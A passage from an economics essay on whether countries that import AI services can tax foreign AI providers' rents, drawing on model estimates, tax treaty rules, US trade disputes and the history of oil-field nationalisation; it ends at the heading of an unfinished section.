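*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) studies a much smaller change in the European Union, in which machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. The model has no mark-up, so the owners of the machines earn only an ordinary return. The average tax rate is 37 per cent on labour income and about 20 per cent on capital income.

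If Europeans own the new machines, the economy grows by about 12 per cent, but the government's deficit before interest rises by 0.87 per cent of value added. This assumes spending on health care, education and other public services keeps up with demand. If the government holds those services at their old level, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 per cent.

If foreigners finance all the new capital, the deficit rises by 2.9 per cent of value added, whether services keep up with demand or don't grow at all. The foreign owners don't pay the tax on capital, which in this version applies only to residents, or the country's consumption taxes, because they spend their income elsewhere. Taxing capital in the country where firms use it reduces the increase to 0.8 per cent if services keep up with demand and 0.2 per cent if they don't grow. The 2.9 per cent figure is probably too high, because it is calculated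 as if pensions and other spending grow as fast as the whole economy, including the part whose income goes abroad.

These figures imply that about a tenth of value added would go to foreign investors. The economy would grow by roughly 14 per cent, but residents' income by only about 1.5 per cent. The investors would receive this money because they paid for the equipment, not because they overcharged, and part of it would only replace equipment that wears out. Residents would still be slightly better off, because wages would rise by 2.8 per cent, but the outflow would leave their government short of money.

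The wage increase depends on new capital arriving. When Bastani and colleagues hold the amount of capital fixed, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs.

### Can imported AI make a country poorer?

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) starts from the standard result that a country usually gains when something it imports becomes cheaper. If a country buys a billion units of AI a year and the price falls by one cent, its national income rises by about 10 million dollars. A foreign monopolist that raises the price by one cent reduces national income by the same amount.

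In their main model, AI could still leave a country worse off. Firms adopt it because it cuts their own costs. They ignore that the workers they displace will push down wages elsewhere, and that the fees they pay the foreign monopolist will leave the country. If the monopolist takes most of the saving, prices may hardly fall, so displaced workers earn less but pay about the same for goods. The monopolist charges firms for access and for each use, and the access fee keeps some new businesses out of the market. If a government caps only one fee, the monopolist will raise the other.

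The most the monopolist can charge depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. In the office-worker example, if people dismissed from jobs that cost 50,000 would return for 30,000, no employer would pay 40,000 for the AI service. The monopolist can charge the most where workers have good alternatives.

Most estimates of the overall effect on importing countries are more optimistic. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) combines estimates of AI's effect on productivity with a model of world trade. In its central scenario, AI raises income per head in OECD and G20 countries by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year over the next decade. Countries that are slow to use AI benefit from cheaper imports, but their exporters lose customers to competitors that use AI more. At the bottom of the range, a country gains only about 1 per cent in ten years, so little that any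 fees to foreign providers left out of the productivity estimates could easily cancel the gain.

Poorer countries could lose income in other ways. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from world trade over the past half century. AI reduces the need for the labour and raw materials they export, and a few firms in rich countries may win most of the market.

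*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a similar process with robots that replace workers. Rich countries have higher wages, so they gain more from each robot and use more of them. This draws investment away from poorer countries, whose GDP falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, poorer countries' export prices may fall relative to their import prices, and the loss of GDP can become permanent.

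*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) also finds that emerging economies adopt AI later and face a higher cost of capital at first. The paper predicts that the gap will be temporary, though it could last a long time. In both models, a poor country can fall behind because investors put their money elsewhere, even if the country pays nothing to foreign AI companies.

Participants in an IMF workshop held similar views, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). They expected poorer countries to grow faster with AI but gain less than rich ones, and they expected those without reliable energy or data access to lose capital. These were experts' opinions about imagined scenarios, so they add little to the evidence from the models.

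### What would keep the outflow small?

The fees that leave a country depend mainly on how much paid work AI replaces and how much it costs compared with the labour it replaces. In a country like Britain, labour costs are about half of GDP. The table combines that figure with the cheap and expensive services from the office-worker example, assuming that GDP stays the same and all the AI comes from abroad.

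| Share of the wage bill that AI replaces | Cheap service: fees, % of GDP | Of which rent | Expensive service: fees, % of GDP | Of which rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 20% | 15.5% |

Wossnig's 13.1 per cent is close to the bottom right corner, where AI does half the country's paid work and sells for more than four times what it costs to supply. The comparison is rough because output grows a lot in the simulation. The rent is much smaller if AI does much less of the work or sells for much closer to cost. Competition among providers could keep the rent to half a per cent of GDP even if AI replaced half the wage bill.

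Fees can be much larger than the rent, though some of the money stays in the country if the provider uses local data centres. In the table's cheap case, the cost of supplying the service is nine tenths of the fee, so where the provider spends that money matters far more than in Wossnig's long-run results.

Some of the rent can also come back, because people in an importing country can own shares in foreign AI companies, directly or through pension funds. Bastani and colleagues leave this out by assuming that residents receive no income from assets abroad. If residents owned a tenth of a provider, they would be entitled to a tenth of its profits from every country, including their own. Most of this income would go to people who already have savings, and little to those who lost their jobs. But their government could tax the dividends even if it could not tax the company.

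## Can an importing government tax foreign AI providers?

An importing government can tax payments for foreign AI, and value added tax already covers many of them. Making the provider bear the tax is harder. The easiest taxes to collect fall mainly on the country's own consumers, while taxes that target the provider face obstacles from tax treaties and American tariff threats.

### Why does corporation tax miss the provider?

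Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. That means a fixed place of business, such as an office or a factory, or an agent who regularly makes contracts for the company. A Californian company can sell AI to a British insurer over the internet without either, and Britain then cannot tax the profit.

Opening a local office adds little to the tax a foreign provider pays. Suppose a provider sells £1 billion of AI a year in Britain and has a London office that costs £50 million to run. If the office only does marketing, the parent company can cover the office's costs and pay it, say, 8 per cent on top. The office then reports a profit of £4 million and pays £1 million in corporation tax, which is 0.1 per cent of the British sales. This is legal as long as an independent marketing firm would accept similar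 terms.

The insurer can deduct the fee, just as it used to deduct the clerk's wage. The government could refuse the deduction, but the insurer would then owe the extra tax, and the provider would share that cost only if it cut its price.

The fee may also pass through a third country. OpenAI and Anthropic both contract with customers in the European Union through Irish companies, so a German employer's payment goes to Ireland first. How much profit stays there depends on what the Irish company pays its American parent for the technology.

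### What would taxes on the fee collect?

Value added tax, or VAT, is the most common alternative. Businesses charge VAT on their sales and reclaim the VAT they paid on purchases, so the final customer bears the tax. When a household subscribes to a foreign chatbot, the provider adds the VAT of the customer's country to the price and pays it to that country's government. A business that buys the same service usually reports the tax itself and reclaims it at once, so the treasury collects nothing at that stage.

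A government can collect VAT when firms that use foreign AI sell to households. Suppose an accountancy firm charges households 100 before tax and spends 40 of that on foreign AI. At a rate of 20 per cent, the households pay 20 in VAT, whether the 40 goes to a provider in California or to staff in Leeds. Imported AI therefore does not erode VAT the way it erodes taxes on wages and profits, as long as people can still afford to spend. However, the tax falls on households and does not reduce the provider's rent.

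Banks and insurers are an exception. In Britain and the EU they charge no VAT on most of their services, so they cannot reclaim most of the VAT on what they buy. An insurer that replaces a clerk with the 10,000 service from the earlier example owes another 2,000 in VAT. With the 40,000 service it owes 8,000, for a total of 48,000, just below the clerk's cost of 50,000. Wages carry no VAT, so VAT already discourages automation in two of the industries most exposed to AI.

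A digital services tax avoids the problem of permanent establishment because it applies to revenue from a country's users, wherever the company is and whether or not it makes a profit. But most existing digital services taxes would not apply to the insurer's fee. Britain's 2 per cent tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and France's 3 per cent tax covers marketplaces and targeted advertising. A chatbot that carries advertisements might fall under them, but taxing ordinary AI subscriptions would require new legislation.

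The company that pays a digital services tax may not be the one that bears it. A monopolist that could serve each additional use at no cost would have no reason to raise its price, because the same price would maximize its revenue before and after the tax. But a provider has to pay for computing each time someone uses its model, so it would pass on some of the tax. If competition had left it little rent, it would pass on nearly all of it.

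Evidence from other digital companies suggests that customers pay much of the tax. When Britain introduced its digital services tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees to British sellers by 2 per cent and Google added a 2 per cent charge to advertisements in Britain. Google's charge may overstate the cost to advertisers, because Google sells most advertisements by auction and advertisers could respond by bidding less.

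With a withholding tax, the customer sends part of the fee to the treasury instead of the provider, so the government does not need the provider's cooperation. But treaties based on the OECD's model treaty generally rule this out. They treat a fee for using an AI model on someone else's servers as ordinary business income, which the customer's country cannot tax unless the provider has a permanent establishment there. Since 2021 the United Nations' model treaty has included an article that would allow a tax on automated digital services, but few countries have put it into their treaties.

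Even where a withholding tax is legal, the contract may require the local firm buying the service to bear the tax instead of the foreign provider. For the provider to receive 10,000 after a 10 per cent tax, the local firm has to pay 11,111, of which 1,111 goes to the treasury.

The table applies these taxes to the office-worker example, leaving aside any effect on prices or on the customer's own profits.

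| Annual tax on the service that replaces one worker | Fee of 10,000 | Fee of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation tax, provider has no local office | 0 | 0 |
| VAT at 20%, customer reclaims it | 0 | 0 |
| VAT at 20%, customer is a bank or insurer | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Digital services tax at 3%, if extended to AI | 300 | 1,200 |
| Withholding tax at 10%, if no treaty prevents it | 1,000 | 4,000 |

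None of these taxes would make up the treasury's loss in that example, which was at least 7,500 on the cheap service and 15,000 on the expensive one. VAT on banks and insurers, which was not designed with AI in mind, comes closest.

### Would a token tax work better?

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of an AI model. In the version that Irwin and colleagues propose, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents at a rate of 10 per cent. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so the provider could not avoid the tax by moving its servers to a tax haven.

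But they would exempt sales to other businesses, so an employer who replaces an office worker with AI would pay nothing. A tax meant to offset the loss of wage taxes would therefore miss most of the purchases that cause that loss.

Irwin and colleagues devote much of their proposal to stopping providers from under-reporting tokens. The cloud company that runs the model would first compare the provider's figures with its own logs. This is difficult because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and models produce reasoning that customers never see. A provider could also secretly substitute a cheaper model. If the comparison failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. Norway similarly taxes oil at an official price instead of the price companies report. As a last resort, the provider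 would have to show auditors how its system generates and counts tokens.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two stages work, so for now the tax would depend on the most intrusive stage. The cloud companies are also awkward choices as inspectors. In most importing countries they would be foreign companies themselves, Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, and Google runs its own models on its own servers.

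Much of this would be unnecessary if the tax were a percentage of the bill. A tax office could check the invoice, which a business customer already keeps to claim its deduction. The token tax would then amount to a digital services tax. This helps explain why Irwin and colleagues appear to disagree with Wossnig. Irwin and colleagues think token taxes would capture value in the customer's country, while Wossnig groups token taxes with taxes on computing and finds that they largely miss the foreign rent.

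A fixed charge per token would need accurate token counts, but it would be a poor tax even if the counts were accurate. Wossnig describes Dave Friedman's objections to the investor Mark Cuban's proposal for an American token tax. Providers design the software that splits text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing the service. Token prices also fall too fast for a fixed charge to make sense. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would have added less than 0.2 per cent to the price of GPT-3 in 2020, but would have doubled the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025.

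Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations. They point out that if a provider finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a computing tax would fall by half although the service was worth just as much. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to a token tax, since a better model may finish the same job in 500 tokens.

Another objection is that a firm can avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, without paying a provider. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and research into monitoring how companies use them. That would be a lot of surveillance to enforce a sales tax. An importing country also has less reason to worry about this loophole, because a firm that runs its own model stops paying a foreign provider. The government loses revenue, but the country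 becomes less dependent.

Most of the token taxes that politicians and executives proposed in 2026 were for the United States. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that such a tax would make foreign models more attractive. His objection applies to a country that taxes only its own providers. An importing country could tax every provider that sells there, so foreign providers would gain no advantage.

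### Should business use be exempt?

The exemption for businesses comes from Korinek and Lockwood, whose framework is the most careful attempt to analyse these proposals using the economics of taxation. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of it, for instance to build more data centres.

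Revenue from taxes on work shrinks in the first stage. Irwin and colleagues reproduce the paper's formula for the maximum revenue from these taxes as a share of output: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable base shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of output when capital gets 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital gets 90 per cent.

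Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption. People pay for what they consume out of their earnings or their wealth, so a consumption tax at a constant rate falls on both without discouraging saving. They would tax AI services that households buy but exempt those that firms use in production, following a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Taxing a firm's tools makes its production less efficient, so under the result's assumptions a government does better to tax the finished product. For the same reason, they would avoid taxes on robots and computing hardware in the first stage. But they would tax rents heavily, because rents are earnings beyond what an owner needs to stay in business, and the owner will carry on after paying the tax.

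*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter version for policymakers, compares a tax on computing to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and an exemption for business customers would benefit Anthropic. But the exemption follows from a standard theory that long predates Anthropic, and the company had no input into the analysis.

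A bigger problem for an importing country is that Korinek and Lockwood's economic model leaves out foreign owners, who would spend the rent in their own country and so not pay British VAT on it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest corporation tax as one way to tax such rents, but foreign providers largely fall outside it.

Their own principle that governments should tax rent therefore also gives an importing country a reason to tax business fees, if much of those fees is rent. In the office-worker example, a 10 per cent levy would take about an eighth of the provider's rent on the expensive service but all of it on the cheap one. Any higher rate on the cheap service would force the provider to raise its price or leave. A levy on business use makes sense when AI is expensive and does harm when it is cheap, but a government cannot easily tell how much of the fee is rent.

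In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital of the AI systems. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent. An importing country could collect little from this tax because most of the capital would be abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates AI software from the hardware it runs on because taxing each has different effects. An importing country might have some of the hardware, but the software's owner would still be abroad.

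Taxing data centres' electricity has the same limitation. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already measure how much power data centres use, which makes such a tax relatively easy to assess. Virginia has approved one. But companies could move the computing abroad, and it is hard to separate electricity for AI from electricity for everything else. If a country's firms use servers in Virginia, then Virginia, not their own country, would collect the tax on the electricity used to serve them.

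### What happened to governments that tried?

Digital services taxes have raised modest sums. Britain's brought in £358 million in its first year and roughly £800 million in 2024–25, or about 0.1 per cent of the country's tax revenue. France collected roughly €750 million in 2024. These amounts are useful to a treasury but far too small to end a government's reliance on domestic taxpayers.

Digital services taxes were still large enough to cause a trade dispute. Canada planned to tax large companies 3 per cent of their revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, and its parliamentary budget officer expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Canada dropped it two days later and the talks resumed, but they had not produced a deal by October, when Trump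 broke them off again over an advertisement in which Ontario's government quoted Ronald Reagan against tariffs.

A year later Trump threatened a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from countries that impose digital services taxes on American companies. According to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026), he said the tariff would take effect immediately and override existing trade deals. More than a dozen countries already had such taxes. He was responding to reports that several European governments were close to adding their own.

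Trump probably could not act that quickly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10 per cent global tariff under a law that limits such measures to 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act is a more durable tool. It lets the government retaliate against foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory, but only after an investigation.

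The administration has kept using that tool. In July, Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) ruled against 14 economies in a dispute over manufacturing capacity. Neither case was about a digital services tax, but a government considering a tax on AI has good reason to expect a case against it.

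American trade deals can limit a country's ability to tax foreign providers. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes a study of US deals with nine trading partners by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The United States threatened higher tariffs on other goods to obtain promises on matters including digital services taxes, and made no similar commitments in return. Countries that accept such terms give up a tax that might have fallen on the provider. They can normally still charge VAT, which applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, but their own consumers bear it.

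### Could an international agreement settle it?

In 2021 more than 130 countries backed an OECD plan to let the countries where customers were located tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits. It would have covered companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 per cent. Countries would have divided the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin according to where the customers were. In return they would have scrapped their digital services taxes.

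The OECD plan would have raised small sums. A provider with revenue of €30 billion and a profit of €6 billion would have €3 billion of profit above the 10 per cent margin, and a quarter of that is €750 million. A country with 5 per cent of the sales could tax €37.5 million of this amount, which would raise about €9 million at a 25 per cent rate. A 3 per cent digital services tax on the same sales would raise €45 million. A provider that made a loss would owe nothing under the OECD plan.

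The plan has stalled because it could not take effect without the United States, and Trump renounced the wider OECD tax deal on his first day back in office in January 2025. Countries that put off their own taxes while waiting for an agreement now have neither a tax nor an agreement.

Poorer countries have put more hope in a United Nations tax convention. Negotiators are drafting a separate protocol on taxing cross-border services, due in 2027. The United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025, so the protocol is unlikely to change existing US treaties. It could still help countries tax fees that pass through another country, but only if that country signs.

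Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose dividing a tax on automation between countries using a formula that combines each country's shares of usage, revenue, users and physical operations. With equal weights, a country with 10 per cent of the usage, 6 per cent of the revenue, 12 per cent of the users and no physical operations could tax 7 per cent of the total. They acknowledge that without international coordination companies could route transactions through tax havens. The formula is sensible enough, but politics stopped the OECD plan, which already had a formula.

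Irwin and colleagues think a group of willing countries could act without the United States, and cite the EU's success in passing its data protection law and AI Act despite American opposition. Unlike those laws, EU tax measures generally require the agreement of all 27 member states. A proposed EU digital services tax failed in 2019 after Ireland and several Nordic countries opposed it, and Ireland now has even more corporation tax revenue to protect.

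Customs duties are the newest possibility. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) repeatedly promised not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, but that promise lapsed in March 2026. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accuses Brazil and Turkey of blocking an extension to 2030 in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). According to Jose's fuller account, both countries supported an extension but wanted only two years. In May, Turkey dropped its objection to a temporary extension, but a meeting in October ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The next ministerial conference is not until 2028.

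So far the lapse has changed little. Members never agreed whether the promise covered the content of a transmission or only the signal that carried it. To tax AI, a customs office would also have to decide what crossed the border, when it arrived, where it came from and what it was worth. Jose thinks these difficulties discouraged duties more than the promise did. Many poorer countries would still like the option, because they collect customs duties more easily than other taxes.

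That option is already closing. In March a group of 67 WTO members agreed on a way to put their own e-commerce agreement into effect, including a ban on duties between them. In May another group of 23 made a similar promise. Both bans cover transmitted content as well as the signals that carry it, so they would probably apply to AI services. The agreement's standing within the WTO is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised the organisation's head for accepting the agreement's deposit, while the EU defended her. But the United States also wants a ban, and has been securing one country by country. Indonesia, the only member to create customs categories for software and other digital goods, set their rate at zero and has promised the United States that it will abolish them.

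### Which states could live on this revenue?

At today's level of spending, no tax on foreign AI providers could raise much revenue. On the earlier estimates, Britain pays Anthropic and OpenAI between $1.4 billion and $9.9 billion a year. A 3 per cent tax would raise at most about $300 million, or 0.02 per cent of the British government's revenue.

A levy would raise more if AI did half of a country's paid work at the expensive price, so that fees reached 20 per cent of GDP. If the government collected 35 per cent of GDP in revenue, a 3 per cent levy would supply less than 2 per cent of that revenue, a 10 per cent levy about 6 per cent, and a 30 per cent levy about 17 per cent. The government would have to take more than half the fee to depend on AI for revenue as much as Norway depends on oil. The providers could afford this, since more than three quarters of the fee would be rent. But no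 country has charged anything close to that rate, and the United States has threatened tariffs over a rate of 3 per cent.

The United States is much better placed to become a rentier state, because it can tax its providers' worldwide profits without anyone's permission. China could do the same if its companies earned large rents abroad. A few small countries like Ireland could also live partly on AI profits, as long as providers chose to book them there and the United States tolerated it.

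The EU is the largest market among AI importers, but its members would have to agree on a tax and would still raise most of their money from their own people. A poor country that collects only 12 per cent of GDP in tax would need much less AI revenue to become dependent on it. But such countries buy little AI and often have weak tax offices. Collecting even a small amount of AI revenue would be hardest for those that have given up digital taxes and duties in return for access to the American market.

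## How much bargaining power does an importing country have?

Governments that want a share of AI rent are dealing with foreign companies backed by a powerful home state. Oil-producing countries faced the same problem in 1950, and by the end of the 1970s most of them had taken over the companies' fields. An AI importer has less to bargain with, because the oil lay under the producers' own land, while a model can stay on a server abroad. But an importer can choose between suppliers and can download and keep some models.

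### Why do companies lose power once they have invested?

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign company's bargain with a host country tends to "obsolesce" after the company invests. Before a company drills for oil, it can go to another country, and it has money and skills that the government lacks, so it gets generous terms. Afterwards it cannot take the wells away. Local engineers learn to do the work, and if the field turns out to be very profitable, the terms start to look too generous.

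Suppose a company spends 1 billion dollars on an oil field that then earns 300 million a year after running costs. It would not have drilled if it had expected the government to take 250 million of that. Once it has drilled, it will keep pumping for the remaining 50 million, because it would get nothing by leaving. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* argues that it gives companies a reason to interfere in the host country's politics by whatever means they have. An investment treaty is the peaceful solution, since it limits how far the government can change the terms later.

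Vernon's theory fits mines and oil fields much better than factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that companies did not generally lose bargaining power over time. Governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not part of a global production network. Where technology kept changing, companies lost power very slowly and might even gain it. Kobrin measured bargaining power by how much of the subsidiary the parent company owned, which is crude because a government may care more about taxes or jobs.

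Sometimes bargaining power shifts towards a foreign company after it enters a country. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how Mexico had most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived, because they wanted access to its customers. The carmakers became harder for Mexico to pressure once they had close ties to local suppliers and dealers and could promise more new technology.

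### Why did Iran's nationalisation fail?

Iran was the first big Middle Eastern producer to test its bargaining power. Between 1933 and 1948, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (later BP) made £115 million in net profit and paid £118 million in tax to Britain and £69 million to Iran (Painter and Brew, 2023, *The Oil Issue in Iran*). Iran, which owned the oil, received 23 per cent of the three sums combined.

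Iran's finance minister wanted to split profits equally, as Venezuela had recently arranged with its oil companies. Anglo-Iranian offered to raise its royalty from four shillings a ton to six, but it would not change the main terms of a concession that ran until 1993. Nationalists in parliament blocked the deal, and in March 1951 parliament voted to nationalise the industry.

Saudi Arabia got its equal split of oil profits without a confrontation in December 1950. The American companies there could subtract what they paid the Saudi government from their American tax bill, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost. British law gave Anglo-Iranian no such credit. A company's home tax rules therefore helped determine how much it could afford to concede. American rules generally give companies no credit for digital services taxes, which weakens the bargaining position of AI importers.

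Nationalisation gave Iran the wells and the world's largest refinery, but Iran could not sell the oil. According to Bamberg's *British Petroleum and Global Oil 1950–1975*, seven companies accounted for nearly 90 per cent of crude production in the international industry and over 70 per cent of refining and marketing. The six that had not lost assets in Iran did not buy its oil and supplied Europe from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead. They had their own concessions to protect, and buying from Iran would have encouraged other governments to nationalise too.

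Anglo-Iranian also threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. When the tanker *Rose Mary* carried some into Aden, a British court there ruled that the cargo still belonged to the company. The Royal Navy helped enforce the embargo. Time reported in June 1951 that Iranians might keep the existing wells going but could not open new ones, and that they had no worldwide sales organisation and no tankers to deliver the oil.

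Iran's oil industry nearly came to a standstill. In August 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. A group of foreign companies then took over production. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a US Senate subcommittee's report, records that BP kept 40 per cent of the group and American companies got another 40 per cent. Iran finally received half the profits but still had little say over how much oil the companies pumped or where they sold it.

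### What had changed by the 1970s?

The seven companies lost some of their control over the market during the 1960s, as smaller American companies and European state companies found a great deal of oil and cut prices to win customers.

Libya had deliberately let the smaller companies in. Sampson quotes a former petroleum minister who preferred them because they had few other sources of oil in the Eastern Hemisphere and so would produce quickly. By 1970 they pumped half of Libya's oil. Muammar Gaddafi had seized power in 1969, and Marketplace (2011) quotes an analyst who thought smaller companies were also easier for him to bully.

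Gaddafi's government first put pressure on Occidental, an American company that relied on Libya for most of its oil, by cutting its permitted output by more than a third. The closure of the Suez Canal had made Gulf oil slow and expensive to ship to Europe, so Libyan oil was hard to replace. Occidental asked Exxon for cheap oil to make up the loss, didn't get it, and accepted Libya's terms in September 1970. The other companies soon followed. American diplomats in Tripoli thought Libya's threat to stop exports was credible and effective, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State*.

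The Gulf producers then made similar demands together. They threatened a joint embargo if the companies refused, according to Resources' *OPEC Victories in 1971*. The companies gave in that February, agreeing to a higher tax rate and a higher official price, on which they paid the tax. Time's *Oil Power to the Producers* estimated that this would cost the companies an extra $1.2 billion in the first year. It also projected that Iran would earn $1.8 billion from oil in 1971, five times what Anglo-Iranian had paid the country in more than 40 years.

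By then, demand for oil was outpacing new discoveries. Prices jumped in 1973, and nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied nationalisation in 62 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. In a typical year a country had about a 1 per cent chance of nationalising. An exceptionally high oil price raised this to about 4 per cent, and membership of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, to almost 5 per cent.

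Countries were also more likely to nationalise the year after others did. Mahdavi thinks this is because retaliation becomes less likely when several governments act. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since governments may also copy a policy that seems to work.

Iran in 1951 and the oil producers of the 1970s had oil fields that the companies could not move. The 1970s producers also had other buyers, a tight market and allies, and they faced less danger of invasion because Britain was withdrawing its forces from the Gulf and the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The table compares their position with that of a country that buys AI.

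| What helps a government bargain | Iran, 1951 | Oil producers, 1970s | AI importer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets the company cannot remove | Wells and a refinery | Wells | Data centres, if it has any |
| Ability to run them without the company | Limited | Growing, with hired foreign help | Good for open-weight models, none for closed ones |
| Other companies to deal with | Almost none | Many | Several rival providers |
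| Company cannot easily do without the country | No | Yes | No, unless the market is very large |
| Other governments acting too | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Home state stays out of it | No | Mostly | No |

### Can a government hold a data centre hostage?

A data centre is the AI industry's closest equivalent to an oil well. Once a company has built one, it cannot move the building, the grid connection or the cooling system, so the host country can raise electricity charges or property taxes.

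A data centre loses value faster than an oil field. Suppose one cost 10 billion dollars, of which 6 billion went on chips that last about five years. After three years, the chips are worth perhaps 2.4 billion. A government that seized the site would soon need new chips, and the American government controls exports of the best ones.

A government that seized a foreign provider's data center would not get the model. The provider could delete its copy remotely and serve the country's customers from somewhere else. The government could still run an open-weight model on the seized chips, but the seizure would probably deter other companies from building there. A host country with cheap electricity and plenty of land will usually do better by asking for something before the company builds, such as computing time reserved for local firms.

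Kobrin's findings suggest that an importing country would not gain bargaining power by waiting. Providers release new models every few months, so customers keep needing the providers, much as Mexico kept needing the carmakers' latest technology. The country also has the most power at the start, before its hospitals and ministries have built their work around one company's product.

An importing country's main leverage is control over access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Service resumed about four weeks later, after the company added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to its use of their data. These changes cost OpenAI little, and it would have had more reason to resist a demand for a large share of its revenue.

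On the earlier estimates, Britain supplies between 1 and 9 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. If the European Union pays in proportion to the size of its economy, it supplies roughly 7 to 12 per cent. No provider wants to lose that much business, but it could survive doing so, whereas Occidental could hardly have survived without Libya.

### What happens when someone cuts off access?

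Haefner (2026) warns in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that foreign governments can cut off AI tools that firms have come to depend on. No ally of the United States is known to have lost access to American AI altogether. Narrower cutoffs have occurred, several involving other digital services, and the people affected responded in different ways.

China had the strongest response. OpenAI had never officially served the country, but many developers there used its models anyway until it began blocking them in July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies immediately offered them free or discounted alternatives. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies under Chinese control, even those based elsewhere. By then China had strong models of its own, helped by investment that began years before the block.

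Ukraine had much less choice. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to American intelligence, including satellite images from the company Maxar. It restored access within a week, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. This is the clearest case of a government using a digital service to change another country's policy, though Washington had also stopped arms deliveries, and that probably mattered more.

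Sanctions have caused other interruptions. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. That autumn, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

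In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services to the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not agreed to the EU's sanctions, but they still disrupted an Indian company through an American supplier.

A provider can also withhold a model for reasons of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. The caution was reasonable, but it left a private company to decide which banks and power networks could use its best defensive tool. It is less clear how much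 those without access lost, since Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an uncertain gain in its ability to find them.

*AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) reports that AI scares in the news have led countries to debate whether they need "sovereign" AI. Each time a customer is cut off from a foreign provider, other customers have a reason to look for alternatives, as the International Criminal Court did. A provider's home state therefore risks driving customers away if it uses the threat of a cut-off often, and the threat is most useful to it while unspoken.

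### What could an importer use instead?

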